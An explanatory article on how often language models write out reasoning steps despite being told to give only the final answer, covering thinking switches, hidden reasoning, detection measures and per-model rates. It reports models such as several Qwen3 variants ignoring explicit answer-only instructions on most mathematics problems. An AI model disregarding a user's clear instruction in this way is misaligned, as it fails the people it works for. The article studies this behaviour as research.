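# Spontaneous reasoning in language models told to give only the answer: how often it appears and what bare answers show

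## What does it mean to ask a model for the answer only?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Most people use one as a chatbot, typing a question and getting a response. Often they want only the answer, such as a number, a yes or a letter from a list of options, and they tell the model so. A bare answer is a response whose visible text contains the final answer and nothing else of substance. An answer-only instruction is a request, in words, for a bare answer. For example, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, told six models to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning".

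Models often write out their working even when asked for only the answer. Spontaneous reasoning refers to inference steps that a model writes without being asked, or despite being told to leave them out. Writing unrequested steps is a default behavior, but writing them after a clear request for the answer alone is a failure to follow an instruction.

### Tokens, forward passes and written text as memory

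A model handles text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. It runs one forward pass to choose the next token. The pass turns every token so far into a list of numbers, sends those numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A response of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, and the process is the same for reasoning tokens and answer tokens.

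In a single pass, a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the transformer as a circuit of constant depth. Within one pass, each position at a given layer reads only from the layer below, so in a network of L layers information travels at most L steps. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The model can take more steps in sequence only by writing a token, which then enters the network at the bottom. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise describes activation as flowing from shallow layers to deep ones, with a written token making a result from deep in the network available to the next pass from its first layer on.

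This is why earlier tokens can serve as working memory for later ones. Suppose a model has to subtract 20 from 23 and then add 6. Once it has written "3", the next pass takes the 3 as input and only has to do the addition. Without the written 3, the model must do both operations in a single pass through its layers. It may well manage this for sums this small, but a long series of steps, each dependent on the last, can exceed what any fixed number of layers can compute. The comparison with human working memory dates back at least to *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021), which treats the generated text as a workspace where the model can store symbols and refer to them later.

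### Chain of thought, and the models that write it

A chain of thought is reasoning written out as text before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the technique widely known. In its opening example, a model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. The prompt also included a similar problem with its solution. When that solution was only the answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the solution included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

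In Wei and colleagues' experiments, reasoning helped only when models wrote it before the answer. When they wrote it afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, which gave the models extra tokens but no content, did no better. These were 2022 models, and He and colleagues cite later work in which filler tokens reproduced some of the gains, so the result about dots is weaker than it once looked.

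At that time people had to ask for a chain of thought. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes the usual method as appending a phrase such as "Let's think step by step." But pretrained models already had the disposition to reason this way without the phrase. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave pretrained models no such prompt and followed some of the less probable next tokens instead of the most probable one, and chains of thought frequently appeared.

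Chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which means developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on requests paired with good responses. At some point in the development of these systems, they began to write chains of thought routinely without being asked. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) documented the change using puzzles from the cognitive reflection test, short problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote no chains of thought on these puzzles until the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", and then it wrote one every time. The ChatGPT models that followed wrote them unprompted, and the researchers had to ask for the shortest possible answer, without explanation, to prevent this.

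Developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before the response, usually between markers that open and close a "think block". In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out that these traces "really are just text" and that a parser routes whatever follows the opening marker into a separate stream.

A hybrid model has a setting, the thinking switch, that turns that separate stage on or off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that both modes of Qwen3, a family of openly released models on which much of the research relies, use the same weights and differ only in the prompt. With thinking on, the model writes the opening marker, the reasoning, the closing marker and then its answer. With thinking off, the template that wraps the user's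 message adds an empty think block, already closed, so the model continues from a point where the thinking stage is over. It can still write out steps in the text that follows.

Users of some models can no longer fully disable thinking, though they can still ask for a short response. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to disable thinking, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts only a setting that removes the thinking before a response. OpenAI likewise rejects a reasoning effort of "none" for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the GPT-6.2 models.

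### Four places where the reasoning can be

When a user asks a current model the question about the apples, the subtraction and the addition can happen in any of four places. Some of these cases look the same on the user's screen, and others look different.

| Where the steps are | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Visible text around the answer | "The cafeteria had 23 − 20 = 3 apples left. It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9." |
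| A displayed thinking block | A separate field containing "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9", and then the response: "9" |
| Hidden reasoning | "9" |
| Silent computation | "9" |

Hidden reasoning is text the model writes as tokens but the provider does not show. Silent computation is work the network does in its internal activations and never writes as tokens. Every response involves some silent computation, since each token comes from a forward pass, but how much of the problem the network solved that way is an open question in each case. The last two rows look the same on the screen, a bare answer, although one may follow hundreds of tokens of working and the other none.

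A displayed thinking block also needs careful reading, because it may not contain all of the model's reasoning. An openly released model can show its whole chain of thought, but Anthropic's interface returns at most a summary written by a different model, and for the company's newer models it returns an empty field by default. Anthropic's older page *Extended thinking*, written for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered "transparency into its step-by-step thought process".

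A single response can contain reasoning in several places. In a sample from Anthropic's documentation, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block works through three divisions to reach 21, and the visible response then starts over with an explanation of Euclid's algorithm. Hiding the thinking block would still have left the reasoning in the visible response.

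### Three requests that people confuse

The simplest request is the question alone, with no instruction about reasoning. The provider's defaults then determine whether there is a thinking stage. Thinking is on by default in Claude Opus 5.5 and off by default in Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that even when thinking is on, Claude might skip it for simple queries at medium effort. For this kind of request, spontaneous reasoning means steps in the visible response that the user did not request but no one forbade. Many users will welcome these steps.

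Switching thinking off is different from asking for the answer only. It turns off the separate thinking stage but doesn't tell the model what the visible response may contain, so steps that appear there are unrequested but not forbidden. The effort setting has the same limit. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers that lower effort can reduce thinking without reliably shortening the visible response, and that they should explicitly ask for brevity if they want it.

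Researchers disagree about what a model should produce when its thinking mode is switched off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) defines the off mode as a concise direct-answer mode and so counts long worked responses as a defect, "a softened form of thinking". Thinking-mode behaviour that appears while the switch is off is called thinking leakage, though Zhu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for training in the off mode that revives habits of the on mode. Whether leakage is a fault depends on what the developer promised. If the developer promised only an empty think block, a page of algebra in the visible answer is not a fault.

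The wording of the prompt also matters, because it can ask for reasoning even when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints a response by Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, to a competition geometry problem. The prompt opens with "Please reason step by step". The think block is empty, but the visible text goes through numbered steps and at one point backtracks with "Wait". The paper presents this as evidence of imperfect control, and the backtracking does look like the thinking mode, but the steps are not spontaneous reasoning because the user asked for them.

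Of the three requests, only an answer-only instruction says what the response should contain, so inference steps in the visible text contradict it. A problem from Lei and colleagues shows how this differs from turning thinking off. The task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking off and no instruction except to put the final answer in a box, Qwen3-32B set up the equation for the diagonal, solved for the width and arrived at 50. This reasoning was unrequested but broke no instruction. When told to give the final answer directly without any reasoning, the model disobeyed and again named the width, applied Pythagoras and multiplied 5 by 10. When the researchers changed the item to a yes-or-no question about whether 50 was correct, the same instruction produced a bare "yes". This is one hand-picked item, so it cannot show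 how common any of these behaviors is.

Instructions also differ in what they rule out. Lei and colleagues had a softer version that allowed "a very short lead-in" but no explanation, so a response like "The answer is 50" is acceptable. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, a documentation page from a company that serves models to developers, shows a multiplication request that ends "Return only the final integer" and then adds Qwen's command for turning thinking off. The command has a separate effect, because a model can return only an integer after any amount of work in a think block. "Without any reasoning", read literally, would rule out that work too. Lei and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by keeping thinking off, on models that allow it, whenever they gave that instruction.

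### Who wants a bare answer, and what for

Saving money is an obvious reason to ask for the answer only, but much of the cost may come from the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the customer can read them. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer. The customer pays for about 3,300 tokens. Asking for a single number shortens only the 300-token answer. To reduce the reasoning tokens, the customer has to turn thinking off or lower the effort setting.

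Prompts for automatic grading and labelling also ask for bare answers, because a program has to find the letter or label and compare it with a list. The labelling prompt in *AdaCoT* (2025), which sorts questions by whether they require in-depth thinking, offers two labels and ends by ruling out "any explanation or additional comments". Extra sentences in the visible response may interfere with such a program, but hidden reasoning does not.

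Whether a model reasons first matters more when researchers survey it as if it were a human respondent, because reasoning can change the opinion they record. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's numerical ratings with people's. When told that it was a participant in an experiment and had to give reasons before its score, the model matched human ratings less closely. A survey that asks only for the number may therefore measure something different from one that lets the model reason first.

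Tests of what a model can do unaided have the strictest requirement, which is that the model use no intermediate steps, visible or hidden. Researchers who gave ChatGPT cognitive reflection puzzles wanted quick, intuitive responses, so they suppressed the explanations. They found that the models still solved a great majority of the puzzles and credited them with "well-developed intuition". That inference holds only if the models did no hidden reasoning. Someone who repeated the test today on a model that thinks by default and returns an empty thinking field could get equally short answers, even if the model had written a full page of hidden algebra before each one.

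## How is unrequested reasoning detected and counted?

To count spontaneous reasoning, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a response contains any. Instead of reading the response, many have assumed that a model isn't reasoning if its thinking switch is off, its output has no think block, or its output is short. Lei and colleagues reject all three signs, and counterexamples to each are easy to find.

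Qwen3-4B still worked through an algebra problem in its visible response when the thinking switch was off but it had no instruction against reasoning. It used 84 words to rewrite 4 as 2², set 2⁸ equal to 2²ˣ and solve for x.

A missing think block is also an unreliable sign that a model didn't reason. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, as an example of a model that answers without reasoning. It writes no think blocks, but its responses averaged 703 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The answer to such a problem is usually a number or a short expression, so most of those tokens are almost certainly worked steps.

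Short responses can contain reasoning too. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to choose the share of GDP that the United States spent on its military in 2017, it used 23 words to go from evidence, that the figure was around 3% to 3.5%, to the conclusion that the option "3%" was correct. A long response can also lack reasoning that bears on the question. Asked whether Eve was involved in an incestuous relationship, Gemini-3-Flash wrote 137 words about the survival of humanity and the greatest good, never mentioned Eve, and answered "yes".

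### Splitting the response into T and A

Lei and colleagues split each response into two parts, A and T. A is the final answer, or the last one if a program can find several. T is all the readable text before A, whether it appears in a displayed thinking block or in the ordinary response. Responses whose opening words the researchers supplied need a different split. The researchers use three measures to describe T and score A for accuracy.

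The empty-thinking rate (ETR) is the share of responses that are strictly answer-only. Each response i gets a score eᵢ, which is 1 if T is empty and 0 if it isn't, and the rate averages these scores over all N responses:

ETR = 100% × (1/N) × Σ eᵢ

In practice the rule is stricter than the formula, because it also requires the answer to be in a format the program can read, with no substantive text after it. Some providers signal that a model has reasoned but don't return the reasoning as text, and these signals also count towards the decision.

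Question–pre-answer relevance measures how closely T relates to the question, Q. It uses an embedding model, which converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with related meanings get similar lists. If φ stands for that conversion, then:

relevance(Q, T) = 0 if T is empty, and cos(φ(Q), φ(T)) otherwise

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they become unrelated. The researchers instructed the embedding model to look for reasoning that would help answer the question, so that T would not score highly just for sharing words with Q. A benchmark's score is the average over all responses, including those that score zero.

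A high relevance score doesn't show that T contains reasoning, because a restatement of the question is also relevant to it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, since the words "The correct answer is:" scored 0.310, slightly more than the 137 words about the survival of humanity (0.276).

Averaging creates another problem. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B had an average relevance of 0.166 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When the researchers added their softer instruction, which allows a short lead-in, the average rose to 0.346. The model probably didn't reason more after being told not to explain. Before the instruction, 79% of its responses were bare answers, which score zero. Afterwards none were, probably because the model used the lead-in.

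*LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a web page about the same project, lists only accuracy, ETR and a similarity score. None of these measures can distinguish reasoning from relevant text without reasoning.

The explicit inference rate (EIR) in the full paper is meant to do that. A second language model, GPT-5.5, acts as a judge. It reads only Q and T, without knowing which model wrote the text, what instruction that model received or whether the answer was right. It then chooses one of five labels and copies out the words that support its choice:

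- **Generic/off-topic:** a lead-in, formatting or unrelated text.
- **Paraphrase-only:** a restatement of the question or of facts it supplied, with no inference connecting them.
- **Relevant non-inferential:** a relevant fact, definition or description, or an assertion of the answer, with no inference step.
- **Explicit reasoning:** a deduction, computation, comparison, elimination, application of a rule, move from evidence to conclusion, or causal explanation that addresses the question.
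- **Unclear:** text that the judge can't classify reliably.

Only explicit reasoning counts. If jᵢ is 1 for a response with that label and 0 for every other response, including those with an empty T, then:

EIR = 100% × (1/N) × Σ jᵢ

A response counts as reasoning if it contains a single step, even a shallow or wrong one. The EIR formula is the same whether or not the prompt ruled out reasoning, so a 50% EIR is a 50% disobedience rate only if the model was told to give just the answer.

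### Scoring answers to "42 + 79 = ?"

Lei and colleagues illustrate their scheme with six responses to "42 + 79 = ?", all with the same final answer. One is a bare answer, two contain explicit reasoning, two are generic or off-topic, and one is relevant but non-inferential. The invented responses below add a paraphrase and two awkward cases. The final answer is in bold. The relevance column gives rough estimates, since exact scores require running the embedding model.

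| Response | Label for T | Counts towards ETR? | Relevance | Counts towards EIR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **121** | None, T is empty | Yes | 0 | No |
| Let me think about this carefully. The answer is **121** | Generic/off-topic | No | Low | No |
| The question asks for the sum of 42 and 79. **121** | Paraphrase-only | No | High | No |
| Adding two numbers gives their total. **121** | Relevant non-inferential | No | Moderate | No |
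| 42 + 80 = 122, and one less is **121** | Explicit reasoning | No | High | Yes |
| 40 + 70 = 100 and 2 + 9 = 21, so **121** | Explicit reasoning | No | High | Yes |
| **121**, because 42 + 80 = 122 and one less is 121 | None, T is empty | No | 0 | No |

The response that begins "40 + 70 = 100" contains two errors that cancel out, but it still counts as explicit reasoning. In the last response, the explanation comes after the answer, so it falls outside T and is not passed to the judge, though the response still doesn't count as answer-only. This gap makes little difference in practice, because a strict search by Lei and colleagues found only 62 such responses among 445,180 with a boxed answer.

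Other responses are hard to label. If a model writes "42 + 79 = 121" and then gives 121 as its final answer, the equation could be a computation or just a statement of the answer.

One of the seven responses in the table counts towards ETR (14%) and two count towards EIR (29%). The other four count towards neither. The two rates can't add up to more than 100%, because an empty T contains no explicit reasoning. They add up to less whenever some responses contain only lead-ins, paraphrases or assertions, put the explanation after the answer, or give the answer in an unreadable format.

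A low ETR is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-32B had an ETR of 0% under the instruction that allowed a short lead-in and 100% under the strict one. Its text under the softer instruction had an average relevance of 0.319, about the same as "The correct answer is:". Most of those responses probably failed the ETR test because they included a few words that the instruction permitted.

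### Checking the measures against human readers

To validate the measures, Lei and colleagues drew 600 responses, 100 from each of six benchmarks, and checked by hand whether T was empty, which it was in 198. Five annotators independently read the other 402 without knowing which model had written them, what instruction it had received or what final answer it gave. They scored each text from 1 to 5 for relevance and gave it one of the judge's five labels.

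The annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether a response contained explicit reasoning 98.8% of the time on average. This covers all 600 responses, including 198 with no text, which by definition contain no visible reasoning. Excluding those lowers the agreement to about 98.2%. The annotators also agreed closely with one another on this question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance).

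The other two measures had weaker results. The program that computes ETR matched the manual check on 565 of the 600 responses. The other 35 differed because ETR requires the answer to be in a readable format, so it can reject a response that a person would call a bare answer. Relevance had an average rank correlation of 0.829 with the human scores. A standard embedding model without the instruction to look for reasoning reached 0.809, which suggests that the instruction added little.

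GPT-5.5 also shares a developer with GPT-5.4, one of the six models in the study, so a judge from another family is a useful check. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 label the same responses, more than 572,000 in all. The two judges agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a response contained explicit reasoning, and about 96% of the time when T wasn't empty. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to find less explicit reasoning. For multiple-choice questions with thinking off, its labels gave an EIR of 40.7%, compared with 45.6% from GPT-5.5's. A difference of a few percentage points between two published rates could therefore come from the choice of judge.

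The annotators and both judges used the same five labels. Their agreement is good evidence that people and models can apply the definition consistently, but it can't show whether the definition sets the right threshold for what counts as reasoning. Someone who thinks one trivial addition is too little to call reasoning would get lower rates from the same responses.

### Length, marker words and other measures

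The simplest alternative is to measure length, which requires only a token count. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 958 tokens on MATH500, compared with 703 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and treated the difference as a sign that the thinking mode was leaking. But a token count can't distinguish a derivation from padding, and the result depends on the baseline. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has no thinking mode, averaged 2,364 tokens on the same benchmark, more than twice as many as Qwen3-8B.

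Another method is to count words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are common when a model in thinking mode questions its own work. Wang and colleagues counted 646 of them in Qwen3-8B's MATH500 responses with thinking off and none in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. This method detects reasoning in which the model hesitates and backtracks, but misses derivations that go straight to the answer, which presumably filled much of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 703 tokens. The count would also be zero for all seven answers to "42 + 79 = ?".

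A raw total also grows with the amount of text, so Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, divide the number of marker words by the number of tokens. They also found that marker words differ between models. Their list for Qwen3, which includes "wait", "perhaps" and "check", matched 19 of every 1,000 words that Qwen3 wrote in thinking mode, but 5 of every 1,000 from MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model. MiniCPM4.1-8B more often used words such as "since", "notice" and "suppose", so Liu and Honavar combined the lists for the two models. However, "since" and "notice" are ordinary words that can appear in text with no inference in it.

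More marker words don't necessarily mean more useful reasoning. Liu and Honavar raised models' accuracy either by training them further or by adjusting their internal activations to resemble those in thinking mode. For each point of accuracy gained, the adjusted models produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many marker words as the trained ones.

A likelihood-based measure would compare the probability a model assigns to a response under the thinking-on prompt with the probability it assigns under the thinking-off prompt. If the response is much more probable with thinking on, it resembles the output of the thinking mode. This could pick up patterns that no word list includes, but it requires access to token probabilities. It could also miss reasoning that doesn't resemble thinking-mode output, since a plain calculation like "42 + 80 = 122, and one less is 121" might be equally probable under both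 prompts.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, check the responses for reasoning, which is much closer to EIR. It found visible reasoning in 98% of Qwen3-8B's thinking-off responses to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, although those responses contained only 24 marker words in total. Their terms can cause confusion because they call reasoning "explicit" if it is inside the think block and "implicit" if it is in the visible text after an empty think block, while Lei and colleagues would call both explicit.

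### What text-based measures can't detect

All of these text-based measures are limited to what the model returns. A bare answer scores zero for relevance and EIR whether or not hidden reasoning preceded it. ETR can do slightly better when the provider signals that hidden reasoning took place. This may be why Gemini-3-Flash, whose thinking Lei and colleagues could reduce only to a "minimal" setting, had an ETR of zero on every benchmark even under the strict instruction. Its ETR was zero even on the yes-or-no questions, where the judge found explicit inference in only 0.12% of responses across the six models.

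Silent computation leaves no text to score and no such signal. Liu and Honavar look inside the network, using the difference between a model's average activations with thinking on and with thinking off. Their scale places the original model's thinking-off mode at 0 and its thinking-on mode at 1, and they measure how far along this scale additional training moves the thinking-off mode. This requires access to the model's activations, which the commercial services don't provide. The position on the scale indicates how closely the activations resemble those of the thinking-on mode, but doesn't identify the steps the network carried out.

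## How often do models reason when told to give only the answer?

The rate varies widely with the type of question and the model. When Lei and colleagues told six models to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning", at least one inference step still appeared in 62% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems, 5% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 0.1% of responses to yes-or-no questions. The 62% is an average across the models: GPT-5.4 almost never reasoned on the open-ended problems, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen3 model in the study, almost always did.

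Reports of models reasoning unasked date back at least to April 2023. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, gave ChatGPT problems without asking for reasoning and found that it tended to write out the steps for arithmetic but not for symbolic puzzles and several other kinds of task. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) describes a similar split within arithmetic. After the prompt "Calculate:", ChatGPT wrote a chain of thought for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. Neither study told ChatGPT not to reason. Chen and colleagues also give examples instead of a frequency, so their report shows that the behaviour existed in 2023 but not how common it was.

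### The models, questions and instructions

Lei and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They chose models whose thinking the user can control, so that they could turn it off and then see the added effect of a written instruction.

The questions came from six benchmarks, an easier and a harder one for each answer space:

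- **Yes/no:** BoolQ and StrategyQA, whose questions depend on steps that the question leaves unstated.
- **Multiple choice:** MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.
- **Open-ended:** GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

Both open-ended benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, and neither yes/no benchmark does. The 62% rate therefore applies to mathematics problems without answer options. It is weak evidence of how often models reason on open-ended questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", which a model can presumably answer from memory.

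Every prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box. The five main conditions differed in the thinking switch and in one added sentence:

| Thinking switch | Added wording |
|---|---|
| On | None |
| Off | None |
| Off | "Think step by step." |
| Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |

In a sixth condition, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's response, which forces an early answer rather than instructing the model to give one.

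The "off" rows are only approximate for Gemini-3-Flash, whose thinking never went below the "minimal" setting.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The rates therefore describe a model's most probable response to each question. A chatbot running at a higher temperature could reason more or less often.

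### Switching thinking off and forbidding reasoning

Two of these conditions matter most for the question of disobedience. The table gives the explicit inference rate (EIR) for each.

| Condition | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, with no instruction about reasoning | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| Thinking off, and told to answer "directly without any reasoning" | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |

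Only the second row measures reasoning that goes against an instruction. The 99.69% in the first row reflects default behaviour, so anyone who turns thinking off and asks for the solution to a mathematics problem should expect the response to include the working.

The instruction reduced reasoning in all three answer spaces. The number of responses with explicit inference fell by 98% on yes/no questions and 88% on multiple choice, but by only 38% on open-ended problems.

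These rates don't depend much on who labels the responses. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the judge, found reasoning in 61.02% of responses to open-ended problems when models were told to give only the answer. The five human annotators, who read a much smaller sample, averaged 57.1% for the same condition and 100% for open-ended problems without the instruction.

Misunderstanding the instruction probably doesn't explain why the models failed to comply. To check, Lei and colleagues asked GPT what the instruction meant, and its output described a request for the final result only, with no steps or explanation. That is weak evidence about how a small Qwen model interprets the instruction. But the wording leaves little room for another reading, and the Qwen models complied almost perfectly on yes/no questions, which would be strange if they had misunderstood it.

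### How the totals are pooled

The percentages in the table pool all responses, so models that answered more questions have more influence. The researchers ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on their own hardware and gave each model all 36,350 questions in each condition. They used the other four models through providers' interfaces and gave each one 5,687 questions per condition. Over the five main conditions, the two local models supplied 363,500 of the 477,240 responses, or 76%.

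The imbalance is worst for multiple choice, where the two local models account for 87% of the responses in each condition, compared with 61% for open-ended problems and 54% for yes/no questions. The 5.39% therefore mostly reflects how those two Qwen models behave.

When all six models get equal weight, the multiple-choice rate under the strict instruction doubles to about 11% and the open-ended rate falls to about 51%. With thinking off and no instruction, the rates become about 7% for yes/no, 55% for multiple-choice and 99.7% for open-ended questions. The order of the answer spaces stays the same, with yes/no lowest and open-ended highest. Lei and colleagues don't report these figures, but they can be calculated from the pooled rates, the number of responses and the rates for the three Qwen models.

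### From almost never to almost always

Averages of either kind hide how much the models differ. Lei and colleagues report explicit inference rates across all three answer spaces for only one model, Qwen3. The rates for the other three models can still be bounded, because a bare answer can't contain visible inference and the six models' counts have to add up to the pooled count.

For example, the pooled rate of 62.00% on open-ended problems corresponds to about 12,796 responses with explicit inference. The three Qwen models wrote about 11,742 of them, which leaves about 1,054. GPT-5.4 gave 2 responses that weren't bare answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 523, so Gemini-3-Flash must have written at least 529 of the remaining responses, or 26% of its 2,000. The same method gives the other ranges below, all for the strict instruction.

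| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0% | 27.00% | 98.90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 7.05% | 97.78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0.72% | 56.73% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (minimal thinking) | About 1% | About 19–33% | About 26–53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | At most 15% | At most 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | At most 0.1% | 0% | At most 0.1% |

On open-ended problems, the instruction to give only the answer made almost no difference to two of the three Qwen models. All three wrote explicit inference in more than 99.5% of their responses without the instruction. Adding it lowered the rate by about 2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, less than 1 point for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 43 points for Qwen3-32B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest drop was in the middle-sized model.

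GPT-5.4 is the clearest evidence that some models can stop reasoning when told to. With thinking off and no instruction, it gave almost no bare answers to open-ended problems. When told to answer directly, it gave bare answers to all 1,000 GSM8K problems and 99.8% of the MATH problems. But GPT-5.4 is also unusually terse, and on yes/no and multiple-choice questions it still mostly gave bare answers when the prompt said "Think step by step." Its low reasoning rates in those two columns may therefore come more from a habit of leaving out its working than from following the instruction. The open-ended column is better evidence that it follows the instruction, because there the instruction changed its responses.

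DeepSeek-V4-Flash also responded strongly to the instruction to give only the answer. With thinking off but without that instruction, it wrote explicit inference in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. With the instruction, it gave bare answers to 86.8% of the GSM8K problems and 60.9% of the MATH problems.

The range for Gemini-3-Flash needs more caution than the others because the model's thinking was never fully off. Some of the inference the judge found may have come from a thinking field rather than the response.

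Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B also behaved differently on the two open-ended benchmarks, giving bare answers to 93.2% of the GSM8K problems but only 26.8% of the MATH problems. MATH supplied 79% of the model's open-ended questions, which raised its overall rate of explicit inference on them to 57%. If the two benchmarks had contributed equally, the rate would have been between 36% and 38%. Harder problems seem to make this model more likely to ignore the instruction, although Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B gave hardly any bare answers on either benchmark.

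### Differences between subjects

Every MMLU question has four options, so subjects can be compared using the same answer format. The first figure in each table cell is the explicit inference rate with thinking off and no instruction, and the second is the rate under the strict instruction.

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | Science, technology and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 0.0% | 16.2% → 0.2% | 60.2% → 11.2% |
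| Qwen3-32B | 4.1% → 0.0% | 10.7% → 0.0% | 59.7% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 49.8% → 1.2% | 49.6% → 0.4% | 85.5% → 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7% → 1.2% | 69.2% → 0.0% | 83.5% → 5.2% |

When models were told to give only the answer, nearly all the remaining reasoning was on science, technology and mathematics questions. On multiple-choice questions in other subjects, they almost always answered directly. The rates for Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash come from samples of 1,000 MMLU questions, with 200 to 325 in each subject group, so small differences between these rates mean little.

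Among the scientific subjects, the instruction to give only the answer was least effective in mathematics. With thinking off and no instruction, neither Qwen3-4B nor Qwen3-32B gave any bare answers to the high-school mathematics questions. The instruction raised the share of bare answers to 37.4% for Qwen3-4B and 75.6% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 95% or more for both models in most other subjects.

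When nothing forbids reasoning, whether a model gives a bare answer can depend more on the model than on the subject. On 895 questions about moral scenarios, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer every time, while Qwen3-4B always wrote text around its answer. With a one-sentence instruction to give only the answer, both models gave bare answers to all 895.

### The same questions in three formats

The comparison between answer spaces is weak because the benchmarks contain different questions. Models might give bare answers on BoolQ because its questions are about facts and show their working on MATH because its problems require calculation. In that case, the number of admissible answers may have no effect.

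To test this, Lei and colleagues adapted questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro into three formats. In the multiple-choice format, they kept the options. In the yes/no format, they gave one proposed answer and asked whether it was correct, as in the rectangle problem with the proposed area of 50. In the open-ended format, they removed the options and asked for the number.

The table gives the explicit inference rate for Qwen3-32B with thinking off and no instruction about reasoning. It also gives the empty-thinking rate (ETR), which is the share of bare answers, for the two Qwen models tested under the strict instruction.

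| Format | EIR, Qwen3-32B, no instruction | ETR, Qwen3-32B, strict instruction | ETR, Qwen3-4B, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 36.90% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Multiple choice | 86.95% | 94.1% | 63.4% |
| Open-ended | 90.14% | 82.7% | 13.4% |

Qwen3-32B wrote explicit inference less than half as often when it only had to accept or reject a proposed answer. The underlying problems were the same, so the questions can't fully explain the difference between formats. The strict instruction was also easier to follow in the yes/no format, where Qwen3-4B gave bare answers to nearly all the questions, compared with about one in seven of the open-ended versions.

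The same figures suggest that the questions also matter a great deal. On the original benchmarks, with no instruction, Qwen3-32B had rates of 0% for yes/no, 37% for multiple choice and 99.6% for open-ended questions. The gap between multiple choice and open-ended shrank to 3 points when both formats used the same questions. Most of that gap must therefore reflect the difference between MMLU's mixture of subjects and pure mathematics. The yes/no format doesn't guarantee a bare answer, since the rate rose from 0% on BoolQ and StrategyQA to 37% on the numerical questions.

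The yes/no format also had a weaker effect on the smaller model. With thinking off and no instruction, 62.5% of Qwen3-32B's responses to the yes/no versions were bare answers, compared with 12.1% of Qwen3-4B's.

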